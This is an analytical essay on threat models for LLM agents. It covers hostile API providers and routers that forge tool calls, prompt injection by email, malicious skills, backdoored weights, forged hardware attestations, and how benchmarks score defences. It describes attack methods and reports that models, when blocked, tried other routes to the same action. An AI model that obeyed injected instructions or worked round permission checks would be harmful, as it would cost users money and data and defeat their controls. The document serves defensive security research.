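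If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run a reference copy and compare its replies with the provider's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. They sent the same prompts repeatedly to both and measured the difference between the two sets of replies with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*a*, *b*)]

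Here *a* and *a*′ are replies from the provider, *b* and *b*′ are replies from the reference copy, and E denotes an average. The function *k* scores how similar two texts are, for example by counting the positions where they have the same character. If both sources produce the same texts with the same probabilities, the result is 0. It is larger when replies resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source. The auditor then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

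With about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried. They then applied it to commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints, 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, only one or two of the 31 would be expected to be false alarms.

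A difference doesn't show bad faith, because quantisation or a fault in the provider's software can cause one. The count is also more than two years old, and most of those endpoints will have changed since.

Later work has found the test easier to evade than the 2024 results might suggest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined providers that quantise a model or substitute another for only some requests. Tests that use only the text of the replies were poor at detecting such subtle changes. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each token works better, but many providers don't reveal them. An attack that targets only one payment in a thousand would be even harder to detect.

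*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial services that sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. It identified 17 services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them. Some of the tests used fingerprinting, which tries to identify a model from characteristic features of its replies. Of these fingerprint tests, 45.83% failed to confirm the advertised model. This is stronger evidence of deception than serving a quantised Llama model, because these sellers were charging for a particular company's product. But three services chosen from a grey market are weak evidence about established providers, and a supplier further along the chain could have made the substitution.

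A seller who swaps in a cheaper model can harm the workshop even if the only motive is to save money. Low-cost models tend to follow injected instructions more often than flagship models, so a developer who chose a model for its resistance to injection could end up with an agent that the fraudster can attack more easily by email.

### Dishonest, breached or careless

Three providers have published accounts of their own incidents. OpenRouter links to all three, and Cornelißen summarises what went wrong.

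| Provider | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token by mistake, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts | Three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked the company's full protections and could read requests during processing | One model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
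| Novita | A routing error sent some MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own API | No dates given |

None of these companies meant to harm its customers, but the incidents gave outsiders very different kinds of access. Whoever downloaded Together AI's samples could read old prompts but could not change replies. The attacker at Phala controlled the server that was processing requests, and could probably have altered its outputs as well. During that time, Phala's customers faced much the same threat as if the company itself had been hostile. No attacker was involved at Novita, which mistakenly sent customers' text to a company they hadn't chosen, whose own systems were opening links.

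Deliberate dishonesty by a provider is harder to establish. The clearest case is the marketplace sellers who tried out customers' passwords, and they were individuals rather than companies with a reputation to lose. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating two large laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anthropic, which competes with both, had alleged in September that they were routing sensitive user data to its Claude models. The allegation is unresolved and does not include tampering with replies.

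Providers have therefore been observed reading or leaking prompts, and there is at least good reason to suspect that some in the grey market serve a cheaper model than they advertise. A provider that forges tool calls to rob its users remains hypothetical on this evidence. An established company would have little reason to risk its business for the workshop's €1,840, and it would be the obvious suspect if several customers lost money in the same way. An intruder on its servers would have no such business to protect. The attackers Dragos caught wanted credentials and computing power, which they could use without altering any replies, but an agent that can make payments would give them a reason to alter replies.

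## What a user can still do when the provider is hostile

If a provider altered replies, or an intruder did so on its servers, the user might seem to have no defence. The argument for this is short. An honest provider returns *y* = *M*(*s*, *u*, earlier steps). A hostile one returns

*y* = *A*(*s*, *u*, earlier steps)

where *A* is any procedure the provider likes, including one that never runs the model. The client receives only *y* and can't tell how the provider produced it.

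Most defences against hostile emails fail against a hostile provider. A warning in the system prompt is part of *s*, which *A* can ignore. Training improves *M*, but the provider doesn't have to run *M*. If the provider runs a filter, it can also switch it off. Asking the model to explain its actions doesn't help either. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) proposes a way to find the step at which a backdoored agent misbehaved, and assumes that the model can still explain its own reasoning. That assumption is fair if the attacker poisoned the model and then lost control of it, but a hostile provider can fake the explanation as easily as it can fake a tool call.

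The provider has also read everything the client sent, and nothing the user does afterwards can take it back.

A hostile provider can return any text, but the client still decides whether to act on it.

### What a permission check still limits

If the client carries out only the actions that *G* allows, the loss from a single action is at most

max { *L*(*a*) : *G* allows *a* }

where *L*(*a*) is what the user loses if the client carries out action *a*. The provider chooses *a*, but it doesn't choose what *G* allows.

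A small firm might run an invoice agent behind a permission check that allows payments of up to £500 to three approved payees, lets the agent read invoices and blocks everything else. A false payment call from the provider can then cost the firm at most £500, and the money can only go to one of the three payees. The provider gains nothing unless it has an arrangement with one of them, and an honest payee will probably return the money.

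But the provider writes every reply, so it can ask for many payments. If the firm has £20,000 in its account, 40 payments of £500 would empty it without breaking either rule. The firm also needs a limit on the total.

| Rules in the permission check | Most that the provider could move |
|---|---|
| Three payees, £500 per payment | £20,000, in 40 payments |
| The same, with a limit of £1,500 a week | £1,500 a week, or £6,000 if someone checks the bank statement every four weeks |
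| The same, and each payment must match an unpaid order in the firm's records | Only what the firm already owes |

The person checking the statement has to get it from the bank, because the provider writes the agent's reports. The last rule works only if the agent can't edit the orders. Even then, the provider could withhold payments until suppliers complained.

A hostile provider can also reuse a person's approval. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) sets out eight rules for the software that runs tool calls, meant to hold even when the model follows hostile instructions. One rule is that each approval can be used only once. Without it, a provider could wait for the owner to approve a genuine payment and then repeat the call.

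*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a permission check against an unusually strong adversary, the model itself, because the researchers were worried about future AI systems escaping human control. This adversary knows every rule, can split a forbidden transfer into steps that look harmless, and may try to change the rules. A hostile provider could do the same. The permission check turns each proposed action into logical constraints. A solver, a program that checks whether constraints can all be true together, then blocks any action that would break a fixed rule. In a multi-step money-transfer test, no attack succeeded and no legitimate action was blocked. The core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

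Those results apply only to the scenarios tested. They also depend on the adversary acting only through the check and being unable to alter it, but a real provider may be able to bypass the check and alter it. Many programmers use a client written by their API provider, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the provider could weaken *G* in an update. An agent allowed to run any command on the user's machine can also rewrite *G*. The British firm could avoid both problems by setting its limits at the bank, which would apply them whatever the client did.

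### What the provider can still read and say

Permission to read is more dangerous with a hostile provider than with a hostile email. If the provider returns a call that reads the inbox, the client will send the contents back as a tool result. The workshop's *G* allows any reading, so its provider could request every email the agent can open. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, their system stopped a model from moving a company's data out during 12 rounds of attempts. That result doesn't apply to a hostile provider, which has the data as soon as the client sends it to the model.

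The user can limit this by sending less data. The British firm could restrict the agent to a folder of invoices. It could also replace account numbers with labels, so that the model outputs an instruction to pay "payee B" and the client looks up the number. The provider then wouldn't see or choose the account number. Xie and colleagues describe systems that mask sensitive parts of a prompt and restore them in the reply, mainly to keep data private from the provider. Their own design doesn't use masking, because rewriting text can break tool calls. The provider also has to see enough of each invoice to process it, so masking probably can't hide what the firm buys or how much it pays.

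The provider can give false advice without a tool call, so the advice never passes through *G*. It could tell the firm's owner that a tax bill of £9,000 is due to a certain account, or that one supplier is more reliable than another. *Manipulating Prompts and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LLM* studies a provider that alters the user's prompt to get the answer it wants. The £500 limit applies only to the agent, and the owner may be able to pay £50,000 by hand. The owner can check a tax bill with the tax office, but a slightly slanted comparison of suppliers is much harder to check, and the owner is probably using the agent to avoid that work.

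### Tests that miss rare attacks

A cautious customer might test the provider before trusting it. Suppose the provider attacks one request in 100,000, chosen at random, and the customer sends 10,000 test requests. The chance that the tests include at least one attack is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − *e*^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

Raising this to 95% would take about 300,000 tests. The calculation also assumes that the customer would recognise a false reply, which is easy if the reply contains an altered account number but hard if it gives poor advice.

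A real attacker would have no reason to choose which requests to attack at random. If the provider attacks only the workshop's requests, tests from other accounts will not detect the attack, however many are run.

The newest auditing method is good at a different job. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, detect routers and resellers that substitute another model for the one they advertise. Their test repeatedly asks for a simple choice, such as picking a number at random from a list. Models favour some answers over others, and their preferences differ. For each question *j*, the auditor compares the suspect service's answers with those of a trusted service and calculates a *p*-value, *p*ⱼ, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two behaved identically. The Cauchy combination test then merges the results. In its standard form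 with *J* equally weighted questions, it computes

*T* = (1/*J*) Σⱼ tan[(½ − *p*ⱼ)π], and a combined *p* ≈ ½ − arctan(*T*)/π

If one of five questions gives *p* = 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined *p*-value is about 0.005, so a single revealing question is enough to expose a substitution.

Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, using five questions and 250 requests per audit. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents on the four models they priced. A service can fail an audit without swapping the model, because a changed system prompt or setting also shifts the answers.

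However, if the provider alters only one reply in 100,000, a test of 250 requests has only a 0.25% chance of including an altered reply, and one odd answer would barely change the result. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest service might recognise the test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Their method also needs a trusted service to compare against. For a closed model, that is normally the original provider, so the test can show that a reseller's answers differ from OpenAI's but can't show that OpenAI is honest.

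### Routers that prove which code they run

Testing can't establish that a company will behave, so some researchers have tried to restrict what its servers can do. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed AEGIS, a router whose operator can't read or alter the traffic. It relies on an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the operating system can't read its contents, and on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code is running in the enclave.

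AEGIS splits the router in two. A small program in the enclave decrypts the request, passes it to the provider and returns the reply, without changing either. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay in the operator's own software, which receives details such as token counts and timings but none of the text. The enclave's code contains a fixed list of permitted destinations, so the operator can pick one but can't add its own.

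The user runs another small program that checks the router before sending it anything:

1. The program sends the enclave a fresh random number.
2. The enclave returns an attestation that contains that number, a fingerprint of the code it is running and a fingerprint of the certificate for the current connection.
3. The program compares the code's fingerprint with one it stored earlier. It sends the request only if everything matches.

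The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old attestation, and the certificate ties the statement to this connection. The stored fingerprint comes from source code that the operator publishes. Anyone can read the code, build it and check that the fingerprint matches. The operator also has to enter each release in a public log, which makes it hard to give one customer a special version.

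The operator's ability to learn the text has a mathematical bound. Suppose the operator knows that the user sent one of two requests that look the same from outside, for instance in length and timing, and has to guess which. Xie and colleagues prove that

|Pr[correct guess] − ½| ≤ *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + *ε*₃ + *ε*₄ + *ε*₅

Each *ε* measures an attacker's chance of breaking one component: the enclave's secrecy, its correct execution, the attestation, the encrypted connection to the client, or the encrypted connection to the provider. If all five are sound, the operator's guess is no better than a coin toss. The proof also assumes that the code in the enclave leaks nothing, an assumption supported by code review and testing.

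The researchers kept that code to 851 lines so that a user could plausibly have it checked. They planted ten faults in it, one at a time, and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither flagged the clean version. The pilot was small and the researchers designed the faults themselves, so it gives little evidence about whether the agents would find a backdoor that a skilled programmer had tried to hide.

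AEGIS adds little delay. The median delay for a small request was 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay running without an enclave. It rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. Calls to real providers took about a second, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

The team also tried four attacks: altering a tool call, swapping a software package, altering calls only when a trigger appears, and searching the traffic for passwords. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS, because they need access to plain text and AEGIS removes it. Its protection therefore doesn't depend on detecting an attack, unlike the client-side checks that Liu and colleagues tested.

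The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages. Xie and colleagues concede that this can be enough to reconstruct some of the text, because a streamed reply reveals the length of each token. They leave padding, which would hide the lengths, to future work. The operator can also refuse to deliver a request. One of the three services they connected to AEGIS was OpenRouter, which is itself a router that decrypts what it receives, so attesting the first router does not protect a request once it reaches the next company in the chain.

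AEGIS's threat model assumes that the provider is honest. AEGIS sends the workshop's invoices to the provider in plain text and returns whatever payment call the provider sends back, whether or not it is correct. AEGIS does not help a user who connects directly to the provider.

### Signed replies

A provider could also sign its replies to protect them from routers, as Liu and colleagues proposed in their study of routers. According to Crosley, the signature would cover the name of the model, the tool, the details of the call and a random number chosen by the client. It would work much like DKIM, which mail servers use to sign emails. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered such signatures. In August 2026, the draft internet standard *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026) still described model replies as unattributed text whose origin the recipient can't establish.

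Guan (2026), in *AEX*, has worked out such a scheme in detail. The client and the provider each compute a hash *r* of the request. If a router has changed the request on the way, the two values differ. For a reply that arrives in pieces *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the provider also computes a chain of hashes. Leaving out labels and counters, this is

*h*₀ = *H*(*r*), *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(*c*ᵢ))

and the provider signs the last value, *h*ₙ. Altering, removing or reordering any piece changes *h*ₙ, so the signature no longer fits. The client has to reject unsigned replies, since a router could otherwise just delete the signature. It should also wait for the signature before carrying out a tool call, which costs a little time.

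With the signature in place, the router could no longer change the account number in the workshop's *y*₃ undetected. It could still read the invoices, because signing doesn't hide their contents.

A signature doesn't protect the user from a hostile provider, which can sign a false *y*₃ as easily as a true one. According to Guan, a malicious signer's signature proves only that the signer issued the reply. It doesn't show whether the reply is true, which model produced it or whether the provider added hidden instructions. After a theft, the workshop could still use a false payment call with a valid signature as evidence against the provider, or against an intruder with access to its signing key. That possibility might deter a company with a reputation to lose.

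### Providers that prove which code they run

Attestation can also cover the computer that runs the model. Apple does this in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published when the system launched in 2024, says the system may use personal data only to answer the user's request and must keep none of it afterwards, and that nobody, including Apple's staff, may see the data during processing.

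In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the servers there combine Nvidia graphics processors with Intel processors that support enclaves, and outside researchers can check the privacy commitments. Google Cloud says it worked with Apple to develop open-source software for the host machines, and that outsiders can inspect this software.

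Attestation removes the easiest attack open to a hostile provider, because a rule such as "if the customer is the workshop, change the account number" would have to be in the attested code, where an outside researcher might find it. Apple also requires "non-targetability". Converge Digest explains that this, together with anonymous logins, is meant to prevent operators from singling out particular users. The requirement addresses attacks that audits can't detect, in which only one customer ever receives a false reply.

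The user still has to trust whoever approves the code. Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* reports that Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple could approve a malicious version, though a researcher who examined it might discover the problem. Users are also limited to the models that such a service offers. Xie and colleagues note that attested model services let a client check the servers before sending anything, but only for models that the services host themselves.

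Attestation also doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors. It can confirm that the server loaded a particular set of weights, but not how those weights will behave on every input. An attested copy of a poisoned model would behave normally until the trigger appeared. An anonymous login wouldn't help the workshop if the trigger were the timber merchant's name, which appears in the invoice itself. Attestation would still make the attack harder, because the provider would have to train the backdoor in advance and couldn't change the trigger without changing the weights.

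A customer also has to check the attestation each time. The breached server at Phala, which sells access to models running in enclaves, lacked the company's full protections. A client might have avoided that server by refusing to send anything without a valid attestation, but not by relying on the company's description of its service.

### Forged attestations

All of these designs assume that nobody can forge an attestation. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge one. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes their device, which sits between a server's memory and its processor and records what passes between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

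The recorded data is encrypted, but writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise a value without decrypting it. When a processor signs something, a secret number determines which table entries it looks up. The researchers recognised these entries from their encrypted form and worked out one of the keys behind Intel's attestations. They could then sign false statements for code running with no protection, on a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own.

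A related attack from the same year, Battering RAM, makes two memory addresses refer to the same physical location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to this repetitive encryption and says that only a hardware change can fix it. Intel's enclaves for personal computers had used encryption that varied with each write, but according to Chuang and colleagues, the server versions gave this up to protect a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside their products' security guarantees, and that AMD planned no update.

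*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used only software, without opening the machine, to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD's server processors derives its attestation keys.

*TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way, because an outsider would have to get past the guards to install the device. But the guards work for the data centre's owner, so they don't protect customers from it. Attested inference is therefore weakest against a hostile provider that owns its servers, even though it would be most useful there.

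This protection is stronger when one company writes the software and another looks after the hardware. AEGIS runs on Amazon's cloud, so the router's operator has no physical access to the machine. In Apple's arrangement with Google, Apple controls the software and, as Neowin reports, keeps a permanent list of the Google machines that belong to the system, so a key stolen from a computer elsewhere shouldn't be enough to join it. A customer would still have to trust Google not to tamper with the listed machines, though both companies would have something to lose if it did.

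### Two providers or none

A user who doesn't want to rely on special hardware can compare the answers of two providers. The British firm could send each invoice to two companies' models and pay only if both name the same payee and amount. A single hostile provider could then block a payment but couldn't cause a false one.

Comparing two models' answers works better for payments than for most tasks. Two honest models should agree that an invoice is for £340, but they will rarely write the same program or give the same advice. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a second model that reviewed a coding agent's actions missed many of the malicious ones. The second model should work from the original invoice rather than the first model's account of it, because a hostile provider could write that account to mislead the reviewer.

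Using two providers reduces the firm's privacy, because both companies now read its invoices. Suppose that each provider has a 1% chance of being hostile, independently of the other. The chance that both are hostile is 0.01%, so a false payment becomes a hundred times less likely. But the chance that at least one is hostile, and can read everything, is 1.99%, nearly twice as high as before. The providers may also not be independent, since two resellers can pass requests to the same company. Even if both providers are honest, their models can accept the same fraudulent invoice.

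Running a model on the firm's own computer avoids both problems, because no provider reads the invoices or writes the replies. It is the only measure discussed here that keeps secrets, actions and advice all safe from a hostile provider.

Running the model itself doesn't protect a firm from the other attackers. The publisher of the weights may have poisoned them, though it can't read the firm's requests or change its attack later. Running the model also lets the firm use defences that are useless against a provider, such as asking a possibly backdoored model to explain its steps. The fraudster's emails still arrive, and a small model that fits on an office computer may follow them more readily than a provider's best model would. A firm with no technical staff might well be safer with a reputable provider and a strict permission check.

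### Which version of the claim is true

A hostile provider can read whatever the client sends it and can tell the user anything. Instructions, training and filters can't prevent this when the provider controls them, and attestation can help only if the provider can't tamper with the hardware. The user can only send less, check important advice elsewhere or stop using the provider.

The claim is false for actions if someone other than the provider controls the permission check and the records the check reads. A weekly limit at its bank keeps the British firm's losses through the agent's payments to at most £1,500 a week, even if every reply is malicious. A programmer who lets an agent run any command without a sandbox has no such limit, so for that person the claim is almost true as stated.

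## Why defences can be compared only against the same attacker

A payment limit at the bank works against both a hostile email and a hostile API provider, while training the model works only against the email. So nobody can say which of two defences is better without specifying the attacker.

### Six positions side by side

The table compares the attacker positions in the cases so far. It leaves out the malicious user, whose victims are usually other people.

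| Attacker | What they set | What the position costs | Observed in use | Defences that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of an email or web page | Part of a tool result | An email address or a website | Yes, though confirmed victims are few | Training, filters, separating control from data, permission check |
| Writer of the system prompt | The standing instructions | Insider access or a stolen credential | Yes: Grok in May 2025 | Enforced review, signed prompts, tests after each change, permission check |
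| Maker of a tool or skill | A description, tool results and often code on the user's machine | A new account, then someone who installs it | Yes: 341 malicious skills on ClawHub | Pinning, scanning, sandbox, permission check that the code can't reach |
| Supplier of training data or weights | Hidden behaviour, fixed in advance | Getting a developer to adopt the data or model | Only in experiments | Screening the data, permission check |
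| Router | Every output in transit | Customers, a break-in or another router's traffic | Yes: 9 of 428 routers in one test altered tool calls | Direct connection, signed replies, attested router, permission check |
| API provider | Every output | Running the service or breaking into it | Prompts read and leaked, but no known forged tool calls | Permission check outside the provider's control, sending less data, attestation, running the model oneself |

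Power and cost don't rise together. A malicious skill can do more damage than most emails, yet it costs little more to publish.

The permission check is in every row because it acts on tool calls, wherever they came from. Most of the other defences fit one or two rows. Chu states this more generally as a theorem: a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. The theorem covers only detection, so although the workshop's *G* can't detect that an email misled the model, it can still block the payment. Chu also sorted published defences by layer and by how long an attack takes to unfold, which gave 28 combinations. Seven had no published defence, and researchers had already documented attacks in three of them.

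### What a provider can reproduce

Some of these positions can be ranked. Let *Y* be the set of all sequences of outputs that the client could receive. A hostile provider can choose any of them. The author of an email can obtain only the sequences that the honest model would produce after reading some email. Call that smaller set *E*. Then

*E* ⊆ *Y*

If the client and its checks prevent a loss for every sequence in *Y*, they also prevent it for every sequence in *E*, so a limit that holds against the provider also holds against the email. The converse is not always true. For example, training the model shrinks *E*, because fewer emails then work, but does not change *Y*.

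The same argument applies to an altered system prompt, a poisoned tool description and a backdoored model, because all three reach the user through the model's outputs. It doesn't apply to a plugin whose code can rewrite *G*, unless the provider also wrote the client.

The argument also applies only to defences that work whatever the outputs are, whereas attestation and running one's own model protect the user by stopping the provider from choosing the outputs. Neither changes *E*, so a hostile email works as well on an attested model as on any other.

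A router that carries all of a client's traffic can also deliver any sequence in *Y*, so against an ordinary client it is as strong an attacker as the provider. Signed replies would weaken the router but not the provider.

Neither an attacker who writes the system prompt nor one who sends an email is strictly stronger, because each can succeed where the other fails. Suppose the workshop's *G* allowed a payment only if the inbox held an invoice for the same amount. A fraudster could email such an invoice, but an attacker who could only edit the system prompt could not. A model that always ranks its instructions correctly, however, would ignore the fraudster's orders and obey the altered system prompt.

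### Two defences that swap places

When a defence is imperfect, its ranking can depend on how often each attacker appears. In this example, which uses invented numbers, defence A is a model trained to resist injections, and defence B is a permission check with gaps in its rules.

| | Attacks through emails and web pages | Attacks by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| A lets through | 4% | 100% |
| B lets through | 10% | 25% |

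A is better against emails and web pages, and B is better against the provider. Let *q* be the share of all attacks that come from the provider, and suppose that every successful attack costs the same. The share of attacks that get through is then

A: 0.04(1 − *q*) + *q* = 0.04 + 0.96*q*

B: 0.10(1 − *q*) + 0.25*q* = 0.10 + 0.15*q*

A and B let through the same number of attacks when 0.81*q* = 0.06, so *q* ≈ 7.4%. If the provider is behind 50 of 1,000 attacks, A lets through 88 and B about 108. If it is behind 100 of the 1,000, A lets through 136 and B 115.

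The threshold changes if the attacks cause unequal losses. A provider can read everything and wait for a large payment, so a successful attack by the provider might cost ten times as much as one by email. In that case, B is better when provider attacks make up more than about 0.8% of all attacks.

Any single score for A or B implies a value of *q*. A paper that tests only emails and web pages sets *q* to zero, so A scores better. A paper that averages the two columns gets 52% for A and 17.5% for B, which assumes that half of all attacks come from the provider.

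Nobody has measured *q*. A firm that can't afford both defences would probably do better with A if it connects directly to an established provider, since none is known to have forged a tool call. If it buys access on the resale market, it might reasonably prefer B, because the routers there have as much power over outputs as a provider does.

Research on image classifiers has a real example of such a threshold. Training a classifier to resist manipulated images can make it worse at recognising ordinary ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reproduces a comparison in which one classifier trained this way was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was not the best choice at any level of attack. The similarity between 7.1% and the invented 7.4% is a coincidence.

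### One defence with six scores

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores defences separately against four kinds of attack: a malicious user, instructions in content that the agent reads, a poisoned memory and a poisoned skill. It also includes two adaptive versions of the malicious user. One revises the request after seeing how the agent responded, and the other spreads the harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests.

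The paper compares three hand-made defences. OpenClaw Shield checks both what the model reads and what it does, ClawKeeper restricts actions, and the third filters the input. The paper's own system, HARD, has a language model study failed runs and rewrite the defence, which can be a written policy that the agent's model reads, a set of rules that block tool calls, or both. All the tests used an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives attack success rates, and its last row is the unweighted average of the six above it.

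| Attack | No defence | Shield | Input filter | ClawKeeper | HARD (both parts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user, fixed requests | 66.3% | 36.1% | 66.3% | 63.9% | 12.1% |
| Instructions in content | 20.5% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 24.4% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9% | 36.5% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Poisoned skill | 60.5% | 39.5% | 46.9% | 54.3% | 7.4% |
| Malicious user, revised requests | 36.1% | 42.2% | 41.0% | 30.1% | 26.5% |
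| Malicious user, goal spread over several requests | 30.9% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| Average | 46.4% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 41.8% | 12.2% |

Shield clearly has the best average of the three hand-made defences. It has the lowest rate of the three, or ties for it, against all four fixed attacks. But it has the highest rate of the three against both adaptive attackers, slightly above the rate with no defence. ClawKeeper is the best of the three against the adaptive attackers, although against instructions in content it does worse than no defence.

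Only the large gaps between defences deserve much weight, because the test had only about 80 tasks for most attacks and the paper's text and table disagree on some rates. The gap between Shield and ClawKeeper against revised requests is about ten tasks, which is too few to be sure which did better. Shield's rate against instructions in content is 12.8% in the text and 19.2% in the table.

Half of the six settings involve a malicious user, which isn't a threat to the workshop if it trusts its bookkeeper. Its main worry is instructions in content. In that row of the table, one more attack out of 78 failed with Shield than with no defence. Shield also lowered the agent's score for completing the user's own task during such an attack from 24.2 to 14.0 out of 100. The 12-point improvement in Shield's average would barely help the workshop.

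HARD's 12.2% average also doesn't measure how well a single set of rules would work against an unknown attacker. Ruan and colleagues ran the rewriting process separately for each kind of attack, using failures from half of that attack's tasks and testing on the other half. The four scores against fixed attacks therefore come from four sets of rules, each prepared for the kind of attack it was tested against. A company has to install one set without knowing which attacker it will face.

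With no defence, a malicious user's fixed requests succeeded 66.3% of the time and revised ones only 36.1%, which is also odd. An attacker who can revise a request can also leave it alone, so revision shouldn't lower the rate. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* calls this "hardness inversion" and treats it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. Unless the revised requests were for harder tasks, the search for effective revisions was probably too weak.

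None of the six settings lets the attacker change the model or the client. Testing against a hostile provider would probably reverse one of the paper's clearest results. Against instructions in content, the version of HARD that rewrites only the written policy let through 1.3% of attacks, while the version that rewrites only the blocking rules let through 19.2%. But a hostile provider could ignore the policy but not the blocking rules. These two versions are real counterparts of A and B, though nobody has tested them against a hostile provider.

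### Which layer stopped the attack

A success rate also doesn't show what stopped the attacks that failed. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded all the traffic between agents and their models to find out. The attacker was another agent with permission to send tasks, and it tried to get the target to install a program that would leak files. Han ran three attack methods against three agents, each paired with five models, 20 times per combination.

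| Outcome | Runs out of 900 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The same models refused less often in OpenClaw (35% of the time) than in Claude Code (46%), yet fewer attacks succeeded in OpenClaw (24%) than in Claude Code (45%). For one combination of model and attack method, the model complied with all 20 attacks in OpenClaw but none succeeded, while in Claude Code the attack succeeded every time.

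The third agent, Hermes, did best, with 12% of attacks succeeding. It labels each incoming task with a warning that the sender is untrusted. In one combination where no attack had succeeded, Han replaced the warning with neutral wording, and 60% of the attacks then succeeded. Claude Code had no built-in support for such messages and attached no label, so the 45% attack success rate against it partly reflects the test set-up.

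Han tested only one attacker position, but its breakdown of why attacks failed helps in guessing how the agents would fare against others. Of the 657 attacks that failed, 575 failed because the model refused or stopped, which would be no protection against a hostile provider. The software blocked the other 82, about 25% of the 325 attacks with which the model fully complied. That rate may overstate how well the software would block a hostile provider. When the software blocked an action, the models often tried another way of doing the same thing, and a provider could do so deliberately.

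Han chose the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, because the aim was to test the measurement method. The 27% is therefore not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in general.

### When the attacker also has a clock

Even a proof of security depends on exactly what the attacker can do. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with one that is identical except that it never obeys text from outsiders. The first agent counts as secure if a hostile email can't make it reveal anything that the second agent wouldn't also reveal. Dongol used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to settle 25 small examples.

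In one example, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and the permission check then allows one message with that text and no other. A hostile email tells the agent to send a private value instead. The check blocks this unless the private value is identical to the approved reply. Either way, the one message sent contains the approved text.

Dongol proves that the agent is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, because that attacker learns nothing. But when the private value equals the reply, the injected call sends the reply one step early. An attacker who can also see the timing therefore learns whether the two match, and Dongol proves that the agent isn't secure against this attacker. The agent, the check and the email are the same in both cases, so, as Dongol writes, "a defence secure at one point may leak at another".

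Dongol's criterion says nothing about usefulness. A permission check that blocks every call would pass it.

A defence's score can also depend on which model the agent uses. Progent, a permission check whose rules a language model writes, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in its creators' tests, about forty-fold. When Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) reran the test with a small open model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, about six-fold. An attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tried only one hand-written template, so a better attack might succeed more often.

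How well a defence works also depends on the type of attack, even when the attacker's position is the same. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) tested nine defences against five types of attack on GPT-4o mini, now an old model. The defences did well against attacks that switched the agent to a different action but failed against attacks that fitted the context of the task. A false invoice sent to an agent that pays invoices is closer to an attack that fits the context, so an average over all five types would make these defences look safer for the workshop than they are.

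### Attackers left out on purpose

Researchers were urged to state their threat models before LLM agents existed. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which broke several defences for image classifiers, recommended that authors define a realistic threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) expanded this into a set of rules and a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They call the threat model "an integral component of the defense itself", because a claim of security can't be tested without one. If an author doesn't say what the attacker may do, either no attack refutes the claim or an unrealistically powerful one always does.

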